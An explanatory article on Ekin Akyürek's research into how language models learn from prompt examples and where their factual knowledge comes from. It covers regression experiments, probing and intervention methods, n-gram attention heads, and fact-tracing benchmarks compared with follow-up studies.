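# What Ekin Akyürek's Research Implies for Understanding Language Model Internals

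## What does Akyürek's research ask about language models?

A language model is a program that continues a text the user types in, called the prompt, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it to the end. Companies build large models by training a network of billions of numbers on text from across the internet. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, so the people who trained a model can describe the training in full and still not know what procedure the model follows when it answers a question. The field of interpretability tries to identify that procedure. Ekin Akyürek, a computer scientist, has often studied this problem through small, controlled experiments, where the candidate procedures are simple enough to write down.

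Akyürek studied electrical engineering and physics at Koç University in Türkiye, then earned a doctorate at MIT under Jacob Andreas, completing his thesis in May 2025. His research also drew on two internships at Google. In one, he worked with Kelvin Guu and Keith Hall on tracing a model's factual statements to its training text. In the other, he worked with Denny Zhou, Tengyu Ma and Dale Schuurmans on how models learn from examples in a prompt. As of April 2026, his homepage listed him as a research scientist at OpenAI, working on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for general-purpose agents.

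Akyürek's thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (2025), covers most of this work, though its abstract leaves out the tracing of facts. It starts from two findings that are hard to reconcile. It reports that models can recombine familiar pieces in new ways after seeing a few examples, but that their performance drops sharply on altered versions of tasks they normally do well. The recombination is hard to explain if a model only recalls what it has seen, yet the alteration should not hurt so much if the model really works out the task from the examples.

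### What is inside a language model

The assistants in common use, ChatGPT and Claude among them, run on a network design with the name transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set out how it works. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then reworks these vectors, one layer after another. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state it receives:

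new hidden state = old hidden state + what the attention heads bring from other positions + the result of a calculation on this position alone

Because each hidden state is a sum, later layers can still use what an early layer added, and a researcher can split the state into the contributions of separate parts of the model. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token.

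An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can read from. It multiplies the query with each key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to blend information from those positions into the current one. If nearly all of a head's weight falls on the previous token, for example, each position receives information about the token just before it. A layer usually has several heads running in parallel.

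The weights are the numbers that determine how the model forms queries and keys and what it copies. Training sets them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the model computes new hidden states for every prompt.

In-context learning is odd because a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, MIT CSAIL's account of Akyürek's work for general readers, uses the example of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with hundreds of billions of weights. A user gives it several sentences, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment, and then a new sentence without a label. The model can supply the correct label. Whatever it learned from the examples is held in its hidden states and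 is lost when the prompt is removed.

### What the papers ask

Akyürek studies what a model computes from such a prompt, and suspected that it does more than repeat a familiar pattern. Researchers commonly thought, as Akyürek told MIT CSAIL, that a model trained on billions of web pages has probably seen something very similar already and repeats it. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) investigates the hypothesis that the network holds a smaller model in its hidden states and trains that smaller model on the examples as it reads them. The paper tests this on linear regression, which fits straight-line rules to data. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question in small artificial languages.

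Another part of the research concerns the factual knowledge stored in a model's weights. A model can name an author's birthplace when the prompt doesn't mention it, and it sometimes names the wrong one just as confidently. This knowledge must ultimately come from the training text. To find out which part, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) propose a task called fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, which means finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual statement.

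The most recent of these papers examines what happens when the weights do change. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) temporarily update a model's weights on examples from the task it is about to answer and measure how much better it does.

Akyürek may be using "learn" in two senses, which would reconcile two public remarks that seem to contradict each other. Discussing the regression study with MIT CSAIL, he said that models reading examples in a prompt "can learn new tasks". Later, in MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, he called genuine learning "something these models can't do on their own after they are shipped". A transformer trained on a long stream of regression problems can fit a new one without changing its weights, but a finished model can't improve its weights for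 an unfamiliar kind of puzzle unless somebody trains it further.

Still, the earlier remark goes beyond its evidence, which came from small transformers the researchers trained for the purpose. In the test-time training paper, Akyürek and colleagues note that in-context learning in language models does not always resemble standard learning algorithms.

### How to tell which procedure a network runs

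Munich NLP's announcement of Akyürek's talk on the regression study, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, listed "the distinction between behavior and computation" among the topics. A network's behaviour is the answer it gives, while its computation is how it reaches that answer, which is much harder to establish. What evidence would show, for example, that a transformer given a few inputs with their outputs runs least squares on them?

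A proof can show that a transformer is able to run a given algorithm. The usual method is to choose the network's weights by hand so that one layer copies a number, another multiplies, another divides, and together they carry out the algorithm. This also puts an upper limit on the number of layers and the hidden state size the algorithm requires. It doesn't show what training will produce. Akyürek and colleagues write in the regression paper that such sizes suffice to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. A proof that no transformer of a given size could run the algorithm would in a way be more useful, because it would rule that algorithm out for good.

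The natural next step is to look at the trained network's answers and compare them with the answers that known algorithms give. A small case shows why this can work. Let the prompt contain a single example, the input (1, 2) with the output 5, and ask for the output at (1, 0). Assume a linear rule: multiply each of the two input numbers by a coefficient and add the results. (Papers also call these coefficients weights; they belong to the small rule and have nothing to do with the weights of the transformer.)

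Least squares finds coefficients that minimize the squared error. Here many pairs fit perfectly, because any pair works if the first coefficient plus twice the second equals 5. For example, (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit, and for the input (1, 0) they predict 5, 3 and 1. Minimum-norm least squares chooses the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. The sums for these three pairs are 25, 10 and 5, and no other fitting pair has a sum below 5. So the coefficients are (1, 2) and the prediction is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.

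Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, in this case 1 times the sum of their squares. It gives up some accuracy on the example in exchange for a smaller rule. With one example x and output y, the solution is

w = y·x / (x·x + penalty)

where x·x = 1² + 2² = 5. That gives 5 × (1, 2) / 6, or about (0.83, 1.67), and a prediction of 0.83. With a penalty of zero the formula returns the least-squares answer.

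Gradient descent starts with the coefficients (0, 0), which predict 0 for the example, an error of 5. The slope of the squared error at that point is 2 × (0 − 5) × (1, 2) = (−10, −20). One step against the slope at a rate of 0.05 gives the coefficients (0.5, 1), which predict 0.5 for the new input. Copying the output of the nearest example, without fitting a rule, gives 5.

| Procedure | Coefficients | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (1, 2) |
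|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| One gradient step, rate 0.05 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Copying the nearest example | none | 5 | 5 |

A transformer that answers 0.99 at (1, 0) is clearly not copying, and least squares is the best of these four accounts. But a test input can distinguish two accounts only if they predict different answers for it. At (1, 2), the example's own input, least squares and copying give the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built regression problems that the examples do not fully determine, so that different reasonable methods would disagree. They then averaged the squared difference between two predictors' outputs over many random datasets and inputs.

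Even so, different procedures can produce the same output. At a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.05, a single gradient step lands exactly on (1, 2) and predicts 1, as least squares does. This particular coincidence is easy to expose by changing the example to (1, 0) with output 5. Least squares then predicts 5 at (1, 0), while the single step at rate 0.1 predicts 1.

Other coincidences hold for every example. In the original problem, with a rate of 0.05, taking more steps gives predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the prediction reaches 0.999 after ten steps. On any dataset, gradient descent that starts at zero and takes small enough steps approaches the minimum-norm least-squares answer. A network that takes a great many small steps would therefore give practically the same answers everywhere as one that solves the equation directly. Comparing outputs is a good way to rule out procedures, but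 it could never distinguish these two, or any others that compute the same function.

Narrowing the family requires looking inside the network. If the network runs least squares, its hidden states should encode the coefficients (1, 2) somewhere between the prompt and the answer. To test this, a researcher can freeze the network, run thousands of prompts through it, record the hidden states and train a probe, a small separate model, to read the coefficients from them. If the probe succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about the coefficients.

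A successful probe can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may compute the quantity itself. A hidden state that merely stores the input (1, 2) and the output 5 contains everything needed to compute the coefficients, and a powerful enough probe will learn to do the division. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this worry about complex probes, which is why researchers often prefer simple ones and run controls, for instance on a network whose task requires no learning from the prompt. Second, even a simple probe may decode a quantity that the network holds but never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the network's later layers can't always exploit the information a probe can decode.

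An intervention directly tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. A researcher finds where the hidden states seem to hold the coefficients (1, 2), overwrites them with (2, 1), and runs the remaining layers. If those layers apply the coefficients to the new input, the prediction at (1, 0) should change from 1 to 2. If it stays at 1, either the network does not rely on what the probe found or it has a second copy elsewhere. Of the four kinds of evidence, intervention is the only one that bears on cause, and it takes the most work.

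Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that a change which works in one model or setting may fail in another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a more basic difficulty in very small networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every candidate sub-network in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, and many different ones reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then tested two rival algorithms for XOR by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms got a perfect score on the same network. These are toy networks, but a larger one would seem to offer more room for rival explanations.

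Every method has limitations, so it makes sense to combine several. Akyürek and colleagues do this in the formal-language paper, where they inspect attention heads, train probes and compare outputs. They acknowledge that each technique has known limitations but argue that the results converge. This argument is fair, because there is no particular reason to expect a network that only happened to imitate an algorithm's answers to store the algorithm's intermediate quantities as well. But all three techniques observe a network without changing it, so their results can agree without showing which parts of the network produce its outputs.

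When Akyürek's papers intervene, they mostly do so on training or on the design of the network. The fact-tracing study teaches a model new facts so that the researchers know the source of each, the formal-language study builds a special kind of attention head into networks before training them, and test-time training alters weights shortly before the model answers. Such experiments can show that a piece of data or a component affects performance, but not whether an ordinary trained transformer already relies on the same component. The regression study relies instead on a proof, an output match and probes, and changes nothing inside the trained network.

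## Do language models run known learning algorithms on the examples in a prompt?

A small transformer trained only on regression problems answers a new one almost exactly as least squares or ridge regression would. It is harder to show that the network computes its answer by running either algorithm, and harder still to extend the result to a large model trained on ordinary text.

The finding comes from the 2022 regression study, in which Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a long stream of problems. Each problem had its own random coefficients (eight in the main experiments) and 40 input-output pairs, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The training recipe followed *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which had already found that a transformer's errors on such problems shrink about as fast as those of least squares. That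 paper also gave good reason to doubt that the network merely recalls problems from training. A transformer trained on only 10,000 different sets of coefficients did about as well on new problems. Its error with 40 examples was 0.0006, while even the best of those 10,000 sets would have given an error of around 0.5.

### What a transformer could compute

The proofs in the regression study build two algorithms out of simple operations that each fit into a single transformer layer. Multiplication takes a trick, because a layer has no direct way to multiply two numbers stored in the same hidden state. The trick uses GeLU, a curved function that the network applies to numbers inside each layer. Close to zero, GeLU is a straight line plus a small squared term, and since (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab,

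√(π/2) × [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)] ≈ ab

One construction performs a step of gradient descent on an example with input x and output y:

new w = w − 2 × rate × [(w·x − y)x + penalty × w]

The network copies x next to y and computes the prediction w·x, where w is a list of d coefficients. It subtracts y to get the error, multiplies the error by x, and uses the result to adjust w. It then carries the new w to the next input and makes a prediction. The network only has to store a few lists of d numbers, so its hidden size grows in proportion to d, and the number of layers doesn't depend on d.

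The other construction solves ridge regression directly, with the formula w = (XᵀX + penalty × I)⁻¹XᵀY. Here X holds the inputs as rows, Y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Inverting a matrix is awkward for a transformer, but each new example only adds xxᵀ to the matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula turns the old inverse A⁻¹ into the new one:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

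The only division left is by a single number, but the network has to store a d × d matrix, so its hidden size grows with d². With eight coefficients, the matrix has 64 entries.

Each construction covers one step, so a longer calculation needs more copies stacked together. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but there are signs that training finds different ones. The gradient step, as the paper writes it out, takes nine operations, so a 16-layer network doing one operation per layer would have room for only one step. Akyürek and colleagues also found that trained networks with a hidden size of only 16 came close to ridge regression on eight-coefficient problems, which suggests a more compact method than storing the full matrix. Researchers are still producing such constructions. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) builds an exact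 least-squares solver for a simple regression task from a simplified form of attention, and it also concerns what weights could do.

### What trained transformers answer

The best network had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four attention heads. On problems without noise, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. A single gradient step matched its predictions clearly less well, and averaging the nearest examples did worse still. The network matched least squares even with fewer than eight examples, when least squares picks the smallest coefficients that fit. A natural explanation is that the researchers drew the coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero, which made small coefficients more likely.

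When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the network's answers shifted to ridge regression, with

penalty = variance of the noise / variance of the coefficients

This is the best possible penalty for these problems. Noisier examples are less reliable, so the optimal rule shrinks its coefficients more. The penalty of 1 in the earlier worked example would be right if the noise and the coefficients had equal variance. The penalty approaches zero as the noise does, so the noiseless result is a special case of this one.

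This close match is only limited evidence about which algorithm the network uses. Ridge regression with that penalty gives the lowest expected squared error on these problems, and training reduced that same error. Any network that learned the task well enough would therefore give the same answers, whatever algorithm it used.

Networks too small to reach the optimum are more informative. Akyürek and colleagues varied network depth on noiseless problems and found that one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The paper describes these shifts as phase transitions between algorithms. But each label only identifies the closest of a few candidate algorithms, and different candidates can give the same result. On the single example used earlier,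 one gradient step at a rate of 0.05 and ridge regression with a penalty of 5 both give the coefficients (0.5, 1).

Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent on linear rules all produce a linear rule, so doubling the new input doubles the prediction. According to the paper's appendix, the network's predictions are not quite linear when the prompt holds fewer examples than there are coefficients, and become linear only gradually as examples are added. So with few examples, the network is not strictly running any of the three algorithms, however close its answers are to theirs.

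Probes tested whether networks trained on four-coefficient problems encode two quantities, XᵀY and the least-squares coefficients. XᵀY is the sum of each input multiplied by its output, so for the single example (1, 2) with output 5, it is (5, 10). XᵀY became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, which is the order needed to calculate the coefficients from XᵀY. A small neural network read both better than a linear probe did, so the trained network stores them in a less direct form than the constructions do.

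As a control, the researchers probed a network trained on problems whose coefficients were always 1, and the probes did much worse. That is reassuring, but the control is fairly weak because such a network doesn't need the outputs to make its predictions. The bigger problem is that both candidate algorithms use XᵀY. It is part of the ridge formula and gives the direction of the first gradient step from zero. The probe results make it more plausible that the network calculates something like a regression, but they don't show which algorithm it uses.

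### Do transformers simply "do gradient descent"?

In the regression study, gradient descent was the best description only of the one-layer networks, and it described even those poorly. But people often summarise this work as showing that transformers perform gradient descent on their prompts. For example, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as treating in-context learning as an approximation of gradient descent.

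Another paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), proposes the stronger claim as a hypothesis about transformers trained to predict sequences. It shows that a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention, can carry out a step of gradient descent. It also reports that training networks built only from attention layers produces weights that match this construction. This is better evidence for gradient descent than anything in the regression study, but it comes from simplified networks.

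Experiments on standard transformers also give direct evidence against the idea that layers work like steps of gradient descent. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers of up to 64 layers on noiseless least-squares problems with 20 examples and five coefficients. The error levelled off around 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times worse than gradient descent achieves on the same problems. Going from 32 to 64 layers barely reduced it, whereas more layers should keep reducing the error if each one worked like a gradient step.

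Liu and colleagues then made the regression targets ten times larger than in training. Under least squares, ridge regression or gradient descent from zero, the predictions would also become ten times larger, and the squared error would rise by a factor of 100. But the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about 10⁸. So the close match with textbook algorithms seems to hold mainly on problems like those in training.

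In at least one tiny case, researchers have found a network solving the equation directly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained a small transformer to output the least-squares answer, with a penalty that pushed its weights towards zero. The network mainly used layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state, in the same way as the paper's own least-squares construction, but part of its accuracy came from some other mechanism. The regression study had also used layer normalisation to implement division.

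### Learning a small language from examples

The 2024 formal-language study used a task somewhat closer to continuing a text than regression is. Regression requires a single rule for the whole prompt, while continuing a text requires a new prediction after every word. Akyürek and colleagues generated random automata, which are small machines made of states connected by arrows. Each arrow carries a symbol, and following arrows at random produces a string. The machines had 4 to 12 states and up to 18 symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the network had to predict each next symbol. It was tested only on machines it had not seen in training.

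Transformers did this better than nine other network designs, most of which needed a lot of training data to beat a simple counting method called an n-gram model. A 3-gram model, for example, takes the last two symbols, finds every earlier place in the prompt where they occurred together, and counts what came next.

In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each read from the previous position, so together they can make the two preceding symbols available at each position. The head in layer 5 then reads from the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. If the text ends in "nh", for example, it reads whatever came after each earlier "nh". This is an n-gram head that matches two symbols. It does not pick out positions where the machine that generated the text was in the same state, which one might expect it to do if the network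 were working out that machine.

The attention pattern doesn't show what the head does with those symbols, so the researchers also trained probes. The probes recovered the relative frequency of each symbol after the current pair more accurately from transformers than from the other designs, but they recovered raw counts no more accurately. They were also better at telling whether two positions shared a machine state when trained on transformers, though n-gram information may be enough for that, because positions with the same recent symbols often share a state.

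Next, the study compared predictions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one method gives two symbols 50% each and another gives them 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.3. Over the first 100 symbols of the test prompts, the distances from a 12-layer transformer's predictions were as follows.

| Compared with | How it predicts | Distance |
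|---|---|---|
| Learned n-gram reweighting | A small network blends the frequencies after the last two symbols, after the last one, and overall | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | Counts what followed the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | Estimates the hidden machine from the strings | 0.31 |
| True language | Uses the actual machine's probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions are closer to those of a counting shortcut than to the true machine's. Some of the distance from the truth in the last row is unavoidable, because even an ideal learner could not identify the machine for certain from so few symbols. Baum–Welch is a fairer comparison, since it uses the same strings and tries to reconstruct the machine, but the transformer's predictions are closer to counting than to Baum–Welch. They also differ from those of the best counting model, and some of the resemblance may come from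 training both models on the same data with the same objective.

The difference matters when the next symbol depends on symbols further back. For example, a machine might allow the symbol c only after an even number of a's. After a long run of a's, the last two symbols are always "aa", so a 3-gram model can't determine whether c is allowed, but a method that had inferred the machine's rules could. If the transformer relies on n-grams, it should fail on languages like this one even when it does well on average.

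Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads into language models by hand and trained the models on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. In a transformer with 340 million weights, replacing two standard layers with layers that match one, two and three symbols cut the perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a score of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The n-gram heads also improved two other model designs. The researchers tested one-symbol heads alone in one of those two, where they gave only about a quarter of the gain.

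This intervention on natural text shows that matching longer stretches helps predict it, but not that ordinary language models already work this way. If the standard transformer had formed good n-gram heads on its own, adding them by hand should have helped very little. The paper interprets the gain as a sign that models of this size are not good at learning such heads from text.

### From small networks to pretrained models

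The most direct challenge is *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), which points out that the ability to simulate gradient descent does not imply that models trained on ordinary text do so. The networks in the regression study were trained on sequences of examples from the same kind of task they were tested on, while a language model trains on web pages that rarely look like that.

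Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed noticeably. The construction in the regression study takes examples one at a time, so its predictions can depend on order, but LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order even than versions of gradient descent that also take examples one at a time. When the researchers trained the model on the examples by gradient descent, it favoured different words and had a different accuracy than when they put the examples in the prompt.

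These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against the regression study, which places the smaller model in the hidden states, because Shen and colleagues looked for it in the weights. As a stand-in for it, they updated one layer's value matrices, which determine what attention heads copy. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network and leave the question open.

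Akyürek and colleagues concluded that "some in-context learning appears to involve familiar algorithms", a much weaker claim than their critics sometimes suppose they made. They described their probing results as preliminary and left it to later work to find out whether language models behave the same way.

Akata and colleagues have since tested how well pretrained models do regression. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 points from a random curve and asked for the next value. They compared the models with Gaussian process regression, which is roughly ridge regression for curves, and set it up to match how they had generated the data. The models' errors came close to those of Gaussian process regression and were well below those from copying the nearest point. So these models can do more than copy from the prompt, but the researchers didn't look inside them to see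 how.

The models also seemed biased toward rough, jagged curves. This finding is less certain, because the scoring method gives rough curves an advantage, and correcting for that removed the bias in some cases. Further training on smooth curves brought the models' errors on such curves closer to the standard. How a model learns from a prompt therefore depends partly on its earlier training, and developers can change this with further training.

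To find out which components matter, researchers have to disable some of them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) disabled induction heads, the one-symbol version of n-gram heads, and argued that they drive in-context learning. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early on. This score can be misleading. Disabling most of the other heads raised it, apparently because doing so damaged ordinary prediction and left more for in-context learning to do.

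Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeated the experiment on 12 pretrained models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

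Disabling function vector heads hurt accuracy badly. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads that were not also function vector heads hurt it about as much as disabling random heads. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, so results from small networks may not hold for large ones.

Yin and Steinhardt didn't test n-gram heads separately, but they identified induction heads using repeated random sequences, where a head that matches two symbols would also score highly. Their result therefore probably applies to both kinds of head. It also fits the tasks. In the formal languages, the next symbol has usually followed the same symbols earlier in the prompt, so a head can find it there. If the task is to give the opposite of a word, the answer may not be in the prompt, and the model has to recognise the task and use what it already knows.

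The two mechanisms may still be related. In the models Yin and Steinhardt tracked during training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had started out as induction heads.

### Predicting which strategy a model will use

It is possible to predict how a network will learn from its prompt without looking inside it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on a limited number of tasks and compared them with two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy assumes that the prompt comes from one of the tasks in training and works out which. The generalising strategy allows for any task of the same kind, and in regression it amounts to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted a network's output by blending the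 two, with the weight on memorising given by

log-odds of memorising = c × N^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

N is the amount of training, the loss gap is how much better memorising does on the training tasks, and the complexity gap is how much harder the memorising strategy is to write down. At log-odds of 0 the two strategies get equal weight, and at 2 memorising gets 88% of it. Early in training, the simpler, generalising strategy gets more weight. With more training the loss gap matters more, and the network can go back to memorising, though this takes much longer when there are many tasks.

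With only three fitted numbers (c, α and one that sets how strongly complexity is penalised), the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions, including under conditions not used for fitting. The formula also helps interpret the 2022 result, for which Akyürek and colleagues drew new coefficients for every problem, so there was no fixed set of tasks to memorise. The same kind of network trained on a few recurring tasks might have behaved like ridge regression for a while and then stopped doing so.

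Wurgaft and colleagues designed the training data, so they could write down both strategies in advance. They tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. Nobody has a comparable list of tasks for a model trained on the web.

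## Can a model's factual knowledge be traced to its training data?

Researchers can only partly trace a model's factual knowledge to its training data. If they have the data, they can usually find a text that states a given fact. It is much harder to find the texts that led the model to its answer, and these are often different texts.

Suppose a model answers that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. Its training data may contain a sentence that states this. But Akyürek and colleagues point out in their 2022 fact-tracing study that the model could also have inferred it from "Obama was born in Honolulu". If fifty web pages state the fact, all of them may have contributed to the answer, but deleting any one would probably not change it. So the text that states a fact, the text that caused an answer and the text whose removal would change the answer can all be different. Researchers use "proponent"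 both for texts that state a fact and for texts that influenced the model, so a claim to have found a fact's proponents could refer to either kind of text.

### Teaching a model facts from known sources

Nobody knows which sentences taught a fact to a model trained on the web, so Akyürek and colleagues tested tracing methods on facts they taught a model themselves. They fine-tuned mT5-base, an open Google model with 580 million weights, on about 448,000 Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. Before and after fine-tuning, they had the model fill in the blank in sentences such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", where the answer is "piano". The main test used only facts the model had learned from fine-tuning, meaning that the right answer was not among its top three guesses before and was its first guess afterwards.

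The benchmark counts the sentences that state a fact as that fact's true sources. A tracing method receives a question with its answer and scores a set of candidate sentences. It should rank the true sources above the distractors.

Akyürek and colleagues also built a version with invented facts about 5,000 entities that have names like "entity-4". They assigned these facts at random, so the model couldn't have learned them earlier or inferred them from other facts. Each entity has four spellings, including "IV-entity", and each relation has two wordings, so a question may share few words with the sentences that answer it.

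The main score is mean reciprocal rank. Each question gets 1 divided by the position of the first true source in the ranking, and the score is the average over all questions. If the first true source comes first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58, or 58 out of 100. Because only the first true source counts, a method can score 100 and still miss most of the others.

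### Three ways to rank the candidates

BM25, a standard search method, compares words and never uses the model. A candidate gets points for every word it shares with the question, and rare words earn more. The weight of a word is

log((N + 1) / number of sentences that contain the word)

where N is the total number of sentences. In a million sentences, a name that occurs in 10 of them has a weight of about 11.5, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. BM25 also adjusts for the length of the candidate.

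Embedding similarity averages the model's hidden states for each text into one vector, then measures how closely the vectors for the question and the candidate training example point in the same direction.

TracIn uses gradients. A gradient step on a training sentence reduces the error on that sentence, and if the question's gradient points the same way, it also reduces the error on the question. TracIn therefore multiplies the two gradients and adds up the results over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

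influence = sum over checkpoints of (gradient on the question · gradient on the training sentence)

Sentences with large gradients can dominate this score. Suppose a model has only two weights, a question has gradient (3, 4), and two training sentences have gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (10, 0). The products are 5 and 30, so the second sentence ranks higher, even though the first one's gradient points in the same direction as the question's. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the scores to 1 and 0.6 and reverses the order. On the real facts, TracIn's performance dropped by up to 33 points without this correction.

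### Why a word search won

The table gives each method's best mean reciprocal rank. The last row is a crude baseline that gives the same score to every sentence with the right answer.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 67.66 | 100 |
| Embedding similarity | 64.29 | 99.58 |
| TracIn | 62.38 | 100 |
| Any sentence with the right answer | 14.50 | 36.47 |

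On real facts, BM25 beat every method that uses the model, even though the researchers tuned those methods and left BM25 at its default settings. Embedding similarity worked best with the output of the model's first layer, before the model has combined information across the sentence, so much of its success probably comes from matching words, as BM25's does.

TracIn also scored higher with checkpoints from pretraining (62) than with checkpoints from fine-tuning (49), even though the model learned these facts during fine-tuning. If TracIn were detecting that learning, the fine-tuning checkpoints should have worked better.

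BM25's lead on real facts is probably larger than the table shows. Computing gradients for every sentence would have taken too much compute, so the methods ranked a reduced set of candidates: all the true sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. If a method wrongly places one distractor in a thousand above the first true source, that source will usually still come first among 300 distractors. In the full set of 448,000 sentences, about 450 distractors would come ahead of it. The scores for TracIn and embedding similarity are therefore upper bounds, while BM25's score is exact because the set includes its own top results. This also makes TracIn's win on invented facts less certain.

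Akyürek and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble is saturation. If a model already gives the right answer with high probability, there is little error left to reduce, so the gradient is close to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the exact relation. If p is the probability of the right token, the usual training loss is −log p, and

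gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The factor 1 − p is 0.8 when p is 0.2, but 0.01 when p is 0.99. A sentence the model already predicts with confidence therefore has almost no measurable influence.

To avoid saturation, the benchmark uses facts the model got wrong at first, but the right answer may have ranked just outside its top three. mT5 was also pretrained on Wikipedia, so credit for a fact may be spread thinly across many similar sentences. The invented facts avoid both problems, and TracIn ranked a true source first every time on them. But they also share fewer words with the questions, which makes retrieval harder for BM25. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

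The benchmark shows only that two kinds of tool did poorly at one task with one fairly small model, so tracing may still be possible.

### Stating a fact and causing an answer

The benchmark is based on the assumption that a model learns a fact from the sentences that state it. "TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" (2023), which introduced a gradient-based method called TRAK, tested this by deleting sentences from the benchmark's training set and fine-tuning again. The test used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. Deleting every sentence that states one of the answers lowered accuracy by only 12%. Deleting BM25's top results lowered it by 10%, and deleting TRAK's top results lowered it by 34%, even though TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state the fact.

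If a model can still give most answers when trained without any of the sentences that state them, it must have another way to reach them. It could combine two facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It could also learn a pattern, such as that the word for a nationality usually resembles the name of the country. So the 2022 benchmark is a good test of whether a method can find the sentences that state a fact, but a poor test of whether it can find the training data that caused the model's answer.

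Yu and colleagues repeated the deletion test and found that saturation had weakened the gradient methods. When they removed the factor 1 − p from the calculation, deleting TRAK's top results lowered accuracy by 40%, up from 8%. For another gradient method, EK-FAC, this change and a second one increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Their original 8% for TRAK is far below the 34% that its developers measured, so such results seem to depend a lot on the setup.

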